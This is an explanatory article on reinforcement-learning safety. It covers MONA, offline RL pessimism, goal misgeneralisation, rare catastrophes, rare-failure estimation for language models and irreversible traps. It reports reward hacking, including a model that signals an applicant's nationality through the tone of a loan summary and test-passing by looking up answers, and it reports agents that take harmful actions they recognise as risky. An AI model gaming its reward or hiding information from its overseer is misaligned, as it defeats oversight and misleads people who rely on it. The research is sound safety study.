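In MONA's third main experiment, the overseer judged actions by their results. A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject the loan. By design, using nationality increased the reward. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, but MONA did not.

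The researchers then changed the approval. They had a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent was still optimising only one step, but the reward hacking came back. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to take nationality into account.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that approval depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, rather than on its actual results. In the safest version they describe, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole task and adds up the rewards, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

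Avoiding actual outcomes isn't sufficient either. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the optimal value function for the given reward, MONA produces an optimal policy for that reward. They present this as evidence that MONA can in principle match ordinary training, and the proof is essentially the one for premise 1. But if the reward is wrong, the policy is wrong in the same way. In the pump example, an approval of 8.1 for going on would cause the flood even if someone had calculated that number without observing any outcome. The overseer therefore has to forecast what people want rather than the faulty reward.

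This could go wrong even with a skilled overseer. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market that forecasts how well each loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, which would reinforce the behaviour that MONA is supposed to prevent.

### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance in some tasks, because an agent that learns only strategies its overseer can appreciate will miss other good ones. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. Since the reward in Go is correct, missing such moves would have no benefit to offset the lost performance.

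They also acknowledge several limits on what it can prevent:

- It doesn't stop reward hacking within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. In the programming experiment, an agent could still have written a program that simply looked up the expected answer to each test.
- Each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. For a very capable agent, this may be a severe restriction.
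- An agent may still carry out a multi-step hack by accident, if the first step happens to look good on its own. It may also have goals from other parts of its training that lead it to cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because the harm these can do is limited and developers can probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it becomes catastrophic. They suggest better monitoring first. But a developer who waits for evidence of harm may never see it, and without that evidence has no obvious reason to accept the performance lost by using MONA. If the developer does see a reward hack, correcting the reward is probably a smaller sacrifice than using MONA. Farquhar and colleagues propose using MONA where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and the developer doesn't trust the monitoring to catch them all. They compare training against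 a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, since it can select for behaviour that the monitor misses.

There is still little independent evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports reward hacking in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and none with MONA. These figures come from the original team's released data, not a new training run, so they confirm the published analysis but don't replicate the experiment.

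Heath also replaced the ideal approval with one that a program had learned from examples of intended and hacking behaviour. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. Heath's agent had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

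## Situations absent from the training data

Even with a correct reward, an agent can misjudge a situation it has never been in. A TD error corrects the estimate only for a state the agent visits and an action it takes there. If the agent keeps a separate entry for every action, the entry for an untried action stays at its initial value. If it uses a neural network, the estimate shifts as the network learns about other actions, but no reward ever shows whether it shifted in the right direction. Premise 5, that the consequences that matter occurred in training, excludes such gaps. (A consequence can also be missing because it is too rare to turn up even in states the agent often visits.)

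### Untried actions that look good

Suppose state B in the three-state example also has a shortcut, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the run. An agent learns by Q-learning from recordings in which nobody takes the shortcut, and its estimate for the shortcut happens to start at 12. Because 12 is higher than the 9 that continuing from B is worth, the agent uses 12 when it updates A. It values going on from A at 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of 8.1. When it acts on these estimates, it goes to B, takes the shortcut and gets nothing.

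If the agent were learning from its own actions, this first attempt would produce a TD error of 0 − 12 = −12, and the overestimate would soon disappear. But more training on the same recordings leaves the estimate at 12.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error. They proved that Q-learning with a separate entry for each state and action, applied to fixed data, finds the optimal values of a different environment. In that environment, events are as frequent as in the recordings, and every unrecorded action ends the run with a reward equal to the agent's initial estimate, which is 12 for the shortcut in the example above.

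Picking the highest estimate favours overestimates here too. Fujimoto and colleagues showed the harm this causes, using an actor-critic method on a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents learned from the same data at the same time with the same algorithm, but only one of them chose the actions. The agent that didn't choose did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from a fully trained agent. The learner soon preferred actions that the trained agent would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

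An agent that collects its own data can benefit from the same errors, because an overestimate leads it to try the action and observe the result. *A Tutorial* (2025) adds that overestimates can still harm such an agent by making its network's weights explode and reducing its ability to learn.

### Assuming the worst

The usual remedy for fixed data is pessimism, which means giving low values to whatever the data don't cover. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

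α(E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½E_data[δ²]

The last term is the ordinary one, which makes the TD errors small. The term in brackets is the average estimate for actions drawn from a distribution μ, minus the average estimate for the recorded actions. In common versions, μ favours actions with high estimates, so training lowers the estimate for any untried action whose estimate is high. α sets how strongly it does so.

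In the example, the shortcut's estimate of 12 gives it about 95% of the weight in one version of μ, so its estimate falls. The recordings contain the action of continuing, so TD errors keep that action's estimate near 9. The shortcut has no TD errors to correct its estimate, which keeps falling until it no longer affects the agent's choices.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the agent's policy is no higher than its true value in the recorded states. On many benchmark tasks, their method achieved as much as two to five times the return of earlier methods. But their main proofs assume, for simplicity, that every action occurs at least occasionally in every recorded state, so strictly they cover rare actions but not absent ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover new states, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the agent may encounter in use.

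Pessimism can also make an agent miss a better option. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent plays the first machine in every round, however good the second one is.

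Suppose another agent tries the second machine ten times and then settles on the better one. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, this agent wins about 90 rounds and the pessimist 50. If it pays out 10% of the time, this agent wins about 46. Trying the unknown machine is worthwhile here because the agent loses little if the machine is bad and can go back to the first one.

Ni and colleagues' own method considers many models that fit the data and maximises the average return across them. Over 33 datasets, it did about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor. Without pessimism, however, overestimation returned unless the agent simulated far ahead, typically 64 to 512 steps, before relying on a value estimate.

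Conservative Q-learning is still one of the most widely used baselines for learning from fixed data, according to *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026). Recent work mostly tries to refine it. Its results depend heavily on the penalty weight α, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better and more stable results from targets that span several steps. *UNIQ* (2026) varies the penalty from state to state, guided by a theoretical result that four times as much data about an action halves the ideal penalty.

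None of these methods shows what an untried action would do. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) states that a neural network "cannot know the ground truth trends beyond the data range". Pessimism replaces the network's arbitrary extrapolation with a deliberately low guess, which is safer if the recorded behaviour was safe.

### The coin at the end of the level

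Pessimism about actions offers little protection when the actions are familiar but the situation is new. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied such a case in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the run.

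Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 game levels, always with a coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

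This isn't reward hacking, because the reward was correct and the agents got low scores by it.

An agent can still pick up the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. They think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding enemies and lava.

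This can happen without any sign of trouble in training. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a coin 100 steps away has a value of 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.05. In training, the wall was always just behind the coin, so a critic that responds only to the wall can predict returns as well as one that responds to the coin, and TD errors don't favor either critic.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent following it should have stopped there. Instead, the agent went straight through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

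The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if the critic's values were correct.

In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable as a means to a reward, and collecting them all was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

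More varied training can prevent these mistakes. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But a designer has to know which coincidence to remove from the training data. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

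Armstrong and colleagues got the missing information from a person. Their method produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, and the person chose the right one from an example image of each. After further training on the new levels, the agent got the coin 71.7% of the time. The method is proprietary to their company, Aligned AI, which makes the result harder to check.

### Consequences learned from text

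If a critic is initialized from a language model, its value estimates might account for consequences that never occurred during reinforcement learning, because the model's training text describes far more situations than any agent could experience. For example, the model may never have deleted a company's files, but its training text describes what happens when someone does.

*From Word to World* (2025) found that language models can predict how text-based environments respond to actions, and that these predictions help agents make safer decisions. But the models needed training on what actions do in such environments, and their reliability depended on how well that training covered the relevant behaviour. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that ordinary text may provide implicit knowledge of the world, and that training on records of interaction improves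 predictions of the effects of actions.

Shan and colleagues' experiments also suggest that reasoning helps critics with unfamiliar problems. On problems like those in training, their generative critic, which reasons in writing before it gives a score, had 20% less error than an ordinary critic. Its advantage grew to 39% on an easier set of mathematics problems, and to about half on a harder set and on general science questions. Both critics started from models trained on a wide range of text, and the ordinary one probably did worse because it had less opportunity to use what it had learned.

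These critics predicted whether an answer would be correct. Training for that prediction does not teach a critic to lower its estimate because of a harm that the reward ignores, even if its training data included a lot of text about that harm.

### Knowing that an outcome is bad

To choose well, an agent also has to notice that a known harm applies to the current case, judge how likely it is, and weigh it against the benefits of acting. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested some of these abilities separately, using 328 scenarios in which an agent might do something risky, such as deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they are important.

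When researchers described an action in general terms and asked whether it was risky, every model answered correctly over 98% of the time. When shown a detailed record of an agent taking that action, the models recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When they had to act in the same scenarios themselves, they behaved completely safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in more capable models.

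These numbers probably exaggerate the gap. Every scenario was risky, so a model that always answered yes would have got a perfect score on the questions. The scenarios also came from runs in which an agent had already done something risky, which made safe behaviour less likely. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

Reminding the models about safety helped, and having a second copy of the same model check each proposed action helped more. The table shows how often some of the models acted safely.

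| Model | No reminder | Safety reminder | Checked by a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 69% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 17% | 45% |

The second copy had no knowledge that the first one lacked, so much of the unsafe behaviour came from not using that knowledge.

*SEAM* (2026) found a similar gap in more recent agents that operate websites. The models stated the relevant fact correctly in 84% to 95% of tasks, yet carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions. For 81% to 89% of the actions they carried out, the same model, when asked about the same pages, had said the agent should stop. Harmful actions were 17 to 27 percentage points less common when the relevant fact was on the agent's current page, so part of the problem is failing to recall a fact at the right moment. But models that reasoned before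 acting often connected the facts correctly and still went ahead.

The gap also depends on the kind of harm. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that open-weight models recognised a harm and gave guidance anyway at rates from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The models it discusses develop a broad understanding of morality while learning from text, but they learn to refuse in later training, and their refusals rely on only a narrow part of that understanding.

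Further training can narrow the gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) narrowed it by applying reinforcement learning to a model's own written reasoning, though only in simple tasks such as slot-machine problems and tic-tac-toe.

### Giving a penalty the right weight

Questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers test weighting more directly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining to answer earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)λ, so a model should answer only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). A model that is 80% confident should answer when λ is 1, because it would gain 0.6 points on average. It should decline when λ is 99, because answering would lose 19 points on average.

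*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models mostly kept answering as the penalty for wrong answers grew, so their average scores became strongly negative. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Their scores improved when the researchers applied the optimal rule to the confidence the models had stated, so the models had enough information to choose better but didn't give the penalty enough weight.

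*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which leading models declined more often as the penalty grew, but their choices still didn't maximise their expected scores. In another experiment, an instruction to decline when unsure affected behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

Attempts to train models to respond to the penalty have also had mixed results. In one experiment, models were trained by reinforcement learning with the required confidence level stated in the prompt, but their decisions remained insensitive to it. In another, a single model trained to handle different penalties responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better, and at high penalties they beat a fixed rule applied from outside. Those models had learned to give the penalty more weight, but each was tested on the same penalty it had been trained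 on.

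## Catastrophes too rare to appear in the samples

An agent can also take an action thousands of times without encountering its worst consequence. Suppose each attempt at a task ends the run and gives a reward of 1, except for a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving −1,000,000 instead. Declining gives 0. The true value of an attempt is 0.99999 × 1 − 0.00001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9, so the agent should decline.

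After 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that no loss has occurred. The agent's estimate is then +1, and every further safe attempt produces a TD error of 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no signal that its estimate is wrong. If one loss has occurred, the average of the 10,000 rewards is about −99. Neither number is close to the true value of −9. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, the agent needs about 300,000 attempts.

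Even a loss may not change the estimate for long. With a constant step size of 0.1, one loss lowers the estimate from 1 to about −100,000. Each safe attempt then moves it a tenth of the way back to 1, and after 110 of them it is positive again. Losses come 100,000 attempts apart on average, so if the attempts continue, the estimate is positive about 99.9% of the time. Its long-run average is −9, the correct value, but it has the wrong sign nearly every time the agent might use it.

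An agent that acts on its own estimate will decline the task while the estimate is negative, which slows the estimate's recovery. If it still attempts the task 1% of the time to explore, 110 attempts take about 11,000 decisions. A plain average over all attempts is steadier, since after one loss it stays negative until the agent has made about a million attempts, but it adapts slowly when the environment changes.

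Some learners discard the size of the loss. DQN, the Atari program, clips every reward to between −1 and 1, which helps one set of training settings work for games with very different scores. In effect, clipping makes a correct reward misspecified, because the loss then counts as −1 and the true value of an attempt becomes 0.99998.

### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe may later stop avoiding it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) traced this problem to the use of neural networks. Once the agent avoids a cliff, updates about other states can still shift the network's estimates for the cliff, and there are no new falls to correct them. The old falls eventually drop out of the replay buffer, the store of past steps that DQN trains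 on. A bigger penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty drops out of the buffer along with the fall.

The simplest test was a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. The hill rises to the right, and the reward at each step equals the player's position. Each step moves the player about 0.01 to the left or right. If the player goes past 1, they fall off and the run ends. The solution is to move right when below a certain position and left when above it. A DQN agent quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it ended up always moving right.

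Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Leaving out discounting, the Q-learning target becomes:

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here, λ sets the size of the penalty. The fear network draws half of its training examples from a store of danger states, which came shortly before a catastrophe, and half from a store of safe states. Catastrophes are rare enough for the agent to keep all the danger states. On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often did not improve an ordinary DQN agent. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three Atari games tested, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as without it.

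The method requires someone to label catastrophes when they happen and to choose how many steps before one the danger zone begins. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a warning five moves before the fall came too late, so the researchers used 20. They also assume that a good policy rarely goes near a catastrophe. If the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, intrinsic fear lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. But in one of their examples, a robot barber gets more reward for a closer shave, and the best shave is just short of a cut. A good barber would spend much of its time in the danger zone, so ε would be large and the guarantee weak.

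Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found the same kind of forgetting in the video game Pong. They declared the bottom of the screen off limits. A person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every move there, then a classifier trained on these decisions took over. The agent received a large penalty each time it tried such a move. After it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

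To find the cause, they switched off learning, random choice or both, and counted forbidden attempts per game:

| How the trained agent picks actions | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued didn't make attempts rarer. They became rarer only when learning stopped, which is good evidence that the updates were eroding what the agent had learned.

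Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much longer human supervision takes when forbidden moves are rare. The classifier needed about 120 examples of these moves. Early in training, one frame in 166 contained one, so a person spending 0.8 seconds per frame could collect the examples in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only one frame in 100,000 contained one, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

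Recent methods still have trouble with forgetting. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned four parking tasks in sequence. PPO lost earlier skills after the task changed. SAC, an actor-critic method with a replay buffer, kept them as long as the buffer held enough old samples. The experiment measured parking skill, not memory of disasters, but the mechanism is the one Lipton and colleagues described.

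Preserving what an agent has learned doesn't necessarily preserve what it learned about safety. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an agent designed to retain earlier learning forgot less than one trained under safety constraints, but it ignored safety to earn more reward. Changing its reward made it about as safe as the constrained agent on two simulated robots with disabled legs.

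An agent is less likely to forget rare catastrophes if it keeps a simple list of them. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) had agents record every catastrophic combination of state and action and never choose it again. They tested this on a grid where reaching the goal gave a reward of 10 and stepping into occasional patches of lava gave −1,000. The agent with the list never repeated a mistake and was the only one to settle on an optimal policy. When ten agents shared one list, they reached the optimal policy about ten times faster than agents with separate lists.

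Shperberg and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the same states recur exactly, that the list fits in memory, and that the agent learns which action caused each catastrophe. The cause is hard to identify if the catastrophe became unavoidable many steps before it happened, because the last action before it then made no difference. Even if all three assumptions hold, the agent must experience one catastrophe for each entry on the list.

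### Searching for failures

A designer can also look for catastrophes before anyone uses the agent. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company that thinks the harm of one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that the car is worth using, the company would have to test it for at least 100 million miles, and for 95% confidence it would need about 300 million miles without an accident.

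The same difficulty appeared in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. The median of the five agents tested fell once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing even one fall therefore required over 300,000 test episodes, more than were used to train the agent. Of 50 versions of the agent from different points in training, 36 never fell during ordinary testing, so the tests couldn't rank them.

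They solved this by training a network to predict the probability that the agent would fail from a given starting position. This probability is the value function of an opponent that gets a reward of 1 whenever the agent fails. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide training data, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. The search then drew many possible starting positions and tested only the one with the highest predicted risk.

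| Simulation | Episodes to find a failure, ordinary testing | Episodes to find a failure, search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the search won't be enough if the finished agent's failures look entirely different from its earlier ones. A simpler method, which retested every starting position that had caused a failure in training, found no failures for one of the humanoids. That agent had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others.

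Finding a failure also doesn't establish how likely it is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. In the example at the start, an attempt is worth −9 if the probability of the loss is 1 in 100,000, but +0.9 if it is 1 in 10 million. An agent that knows only that the loss is possible can't tell which value is correct.

Importance sampling can estimate such probabilities efficiently by making the rare event more common in simulation and giving each occurrence correspondingly less weight. Suppose a simulator produces the loss once in 100 attempts, 1,000 times its true rate. Each loss then counts as −1,000 instead of −1,000,000, each safe attempt counts as slightly more than 1, and the average is still −9. After 10,000 attempts, the standard error is about 1, compared with about 32 for ordinary sampling.

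The same correction works inside Q-learning. *FIRE* (2022), a method for moving computing services between servers, simulates rare failures more often than they really occur and multiplies the TD error by the real probability divided by the simulated one. This requires knowing the real probability. If a designer wrongly set the probability of the loss in the example to 1 in 10 million, importance sampling would reliably produce an estimate of +0.9.

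Uesato and colleagues needed less information. They knew how often each starting position occurred, but not how often the humanoid would fall from it. By testing risky positions more often and reweighting the results, they could estimate the overall failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes instead of the 510,000 that ordinary testing needed.

### Rare failures of language models

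Importance sampling suits language models well because a model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a tester can calculate exactly how much more likely an altered, less safe version was to produce a particular answer than the original model. If the answer is a failure and the altered version was 500 times as likely to write it, it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers that appear with repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always using the most probable next token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The researchers then altered the models' internal activations to make harmful answers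 more common and used importance sampling to estimate their original probabilities. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and took about 500 samples for probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, by Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), cites a test in which an OpenAI model showed none of the targeted misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 900. They had a similar problem with a small model that developers had trained further to write secure code. Typically, neither the original nor the retrained model failed even once in 2,000 runs, so the test couldn't show whether the extra training had helped. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand runs to show whether it had.

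The method exaggerates the difference between the two models in the unsafe direction until failures become common, then extrapolates back to estimate the real rate. It works for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled runs, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. But it requires full access to the model before and after the extra training.

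Other methods need different information:

- Angell and colleagues need examples of safe and unsafe text to make their altered model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead adjust the model's weights using a score that indicates progress towards the failure. They tested events as rare as 1 in a billion, though only on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller model, the error that 95% of estimates stayed within averaged a factor of about 16. In the example at the start, an error of that size could turn −9 into a small gain.
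- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, don't alter the model. They repeatedly shift their sampling towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal representations.
- Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, then use the ten riskiest questions to predict the worst case among many more. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

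In each case, a tester has to specify the failure in advance, and a program has to recognise it in the model's output. This works for an insecure line of code, but it is much harder when an agent deletes a file that nobody misses for several months, because nothing in the output may look like a failure. These methods also only measure a risk. To change what the agent does, a developer must still use the result in training or block the action.

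### Objectives that focus on the worst outcomes

A designer can also change what the agent maximises instead of looking for rare failures. One option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. In the example, the loss occurs in 0.1% of the worst 1% of attempts, so the CVaR of an attempt is about −999. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore has an even stronger reason to decline than one that maximises the average.

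But the agent must estimate CVaR from samples too. If no loss has occurred in 10,000 attempts, the worst 100 all gave a reward of +1, so the estimated CVaR is also +1. Using CVaR therefore doesn't help the agent avoid a loss until the data contain one.

Learning from only the worst outcomes also wastes most of the data, as *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) and *Return Capping* (2025) both note. When training targets the worst 1% of runs, the usual methods discard the other 99%. Return capping keeps every run but lowers any return above a certain limit to that limit, which gives the same objective if the limit is correct.

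Discarding good runs can stop an agent from learning. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success". Suppose 20% of an agent's runs end with the same lowest score, and the agent learns only from the worst 5%. Those runs are all equally bad, so comparing them doesn't show the agent how to improve, and it has discarded the successful runs that could.

An agent that focuses on the worst case may also do almost nothing. On Shperberg and colleagues' lava grid, a tail-risk method made very few mistakes because it learned to hardly ever move, whether they set it to be cautious or to accept more risk. In the example with the loss of a million, an agent that maximises the CVaR of the worst 1% would refuse even if the probability of the loss were 1 in 10 million, although attempts would then gain 0.9 on average. Whether that is too cautious depends on how bad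 the loss really is.

Some developers apply tail-risk objectives to language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a model to improve its worst answers, in order to prevent rare but very toxic ones. Its own method trains a single model whose caution the user can adjust. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses the shortage of bad examples by training a second sampler to produce low-reward answers more often, so the model can learn from them. Combining the two approaches makes sense because a tail-risk objective gives a catastrophe more weight but doesn't supply any examples of it.

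### What each remedy needs in advance

All these remedies replace some of the missing experience with knowledge from another source. The table applies them to the example with a loss of 1,000,000.

| Remedy | What someone must already know or have | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A way to make the event more common, and the factor by which this changes its probability | About −9, if the assumed probability is right |
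| Adversarial search | A test for failure, the possible starting situations, and a clue to which are risky | Helps only if some attempts look riskier than others |
| Tail-risk objective | How much weight the worst outcomes deserve, and samples that include the loss | Still +1 if no loss has occurred |
| Retained memory of danger | How to recognise a catastrophe and what led to it | With a list, the agent declines after the first loss, whatever its probability |

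Retained memory is the best fit for catastrophes that an agent or a group of agents can survive once. It would suit a fleet of delivery robots in which one breaks a wheel on a kerb, but not a single agent that would be destroyed by its first mistake. Importance sampling and adversarial search can work before any real loss, provided that the simulator contains the relevant danger. An agent whose model already includes the 1 in 100,000 chance needs none of these methods, because look-ahead gives −9 without a single attempt.

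### How people learn about rare events

People choose differently depending on whether they know the odds or have to learn them from experience. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared the two situations in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half of their participants read a description of two options. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, and then made one choice that counted.

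In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had to sample. Across the problems, people who learned from experience chose as if rare events mattered less than their probabilities justified, while those who read descriptions tended to give rare events too much weight.

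Small samples explain much of this. The median participant drew about 15 outcomes, or seven or eight per button. Someone who draws that few has a 43% to 48% chance of never seeing the loss of 32, and people who never saw it had no reason to avoid the gamble. Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws predicted people's choices better than earlier ones. A TD learner with a constant step size similarly gives more weight to recent outcomes, so a loss early in the sequence counts for less by the time the agent has to choose.

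## Irreversible mistakes that cannot be learned by trial

An agent can't use what it learns from an irreversible mistake. This differs from the problem of rare events, which an agent may fail to learn about because it never encounters them. A trap, a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes, may be very easy to enter. For example, a robot might have an even chance of rolling down an unguarded staircase on its first day. If the fall permanently breaks its wheels, the negative TD error correctly lowers the value estimate for the top of the stairs, but the robot can never return there to use the new estimate.

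### Two unlabelled doors

Suppose an agent stands in front of two identical doors. Opening either one gives a reward of 0 and locks the agent in the room behind it forever. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other, the trap, gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the good door is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 and the other is worth 0.

A learner that opens the left door with probability q has an expected return of 99q if the good room is on the left and 99(1 − q) if it is on the right. Whatever q is, the smaller of the two is at most 49.5, so no learner without prior knowledge can guarantee a higher expected return than a coin flip. More computation doesn't help, because the learner has no relevant data before the choice and nothing left to choose afterwards.

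If the doors stayed unlocked, the problem would be easy. An agent that picked the wrong room would come straight out, try the other door, and get a return of 97 instead of 99.

An agent with the correct action values of 99 and 0 opens the right door by one-step choice, consistent with premise 1. But if this is the agent's only life, it can't learn those values from its own experience in time. They have to come from somewhere else, such as a label on the door, a model of the building, or knowledge gained from text.

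### Guarantees that assume a second chance

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with a reference policy, such as the best possible one. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret per step approaches 0. For example, if regret grows like the square root of T, it is about 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. An agent behind the wrong door loses 1 at every step from then on, so its average regret stays near 1.

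Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the choice between the doors the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They list several ways in which most guarantees assume that an agent can recover from any mistake:

- Someone periodically resets the agent to a starting state.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The guarantee compares the agent only with what is still possible from its present state. An agent in the bad room then counts as a success, because every action there is equally good.

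Q-learning's convergence guarantee has the same limitation, because it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

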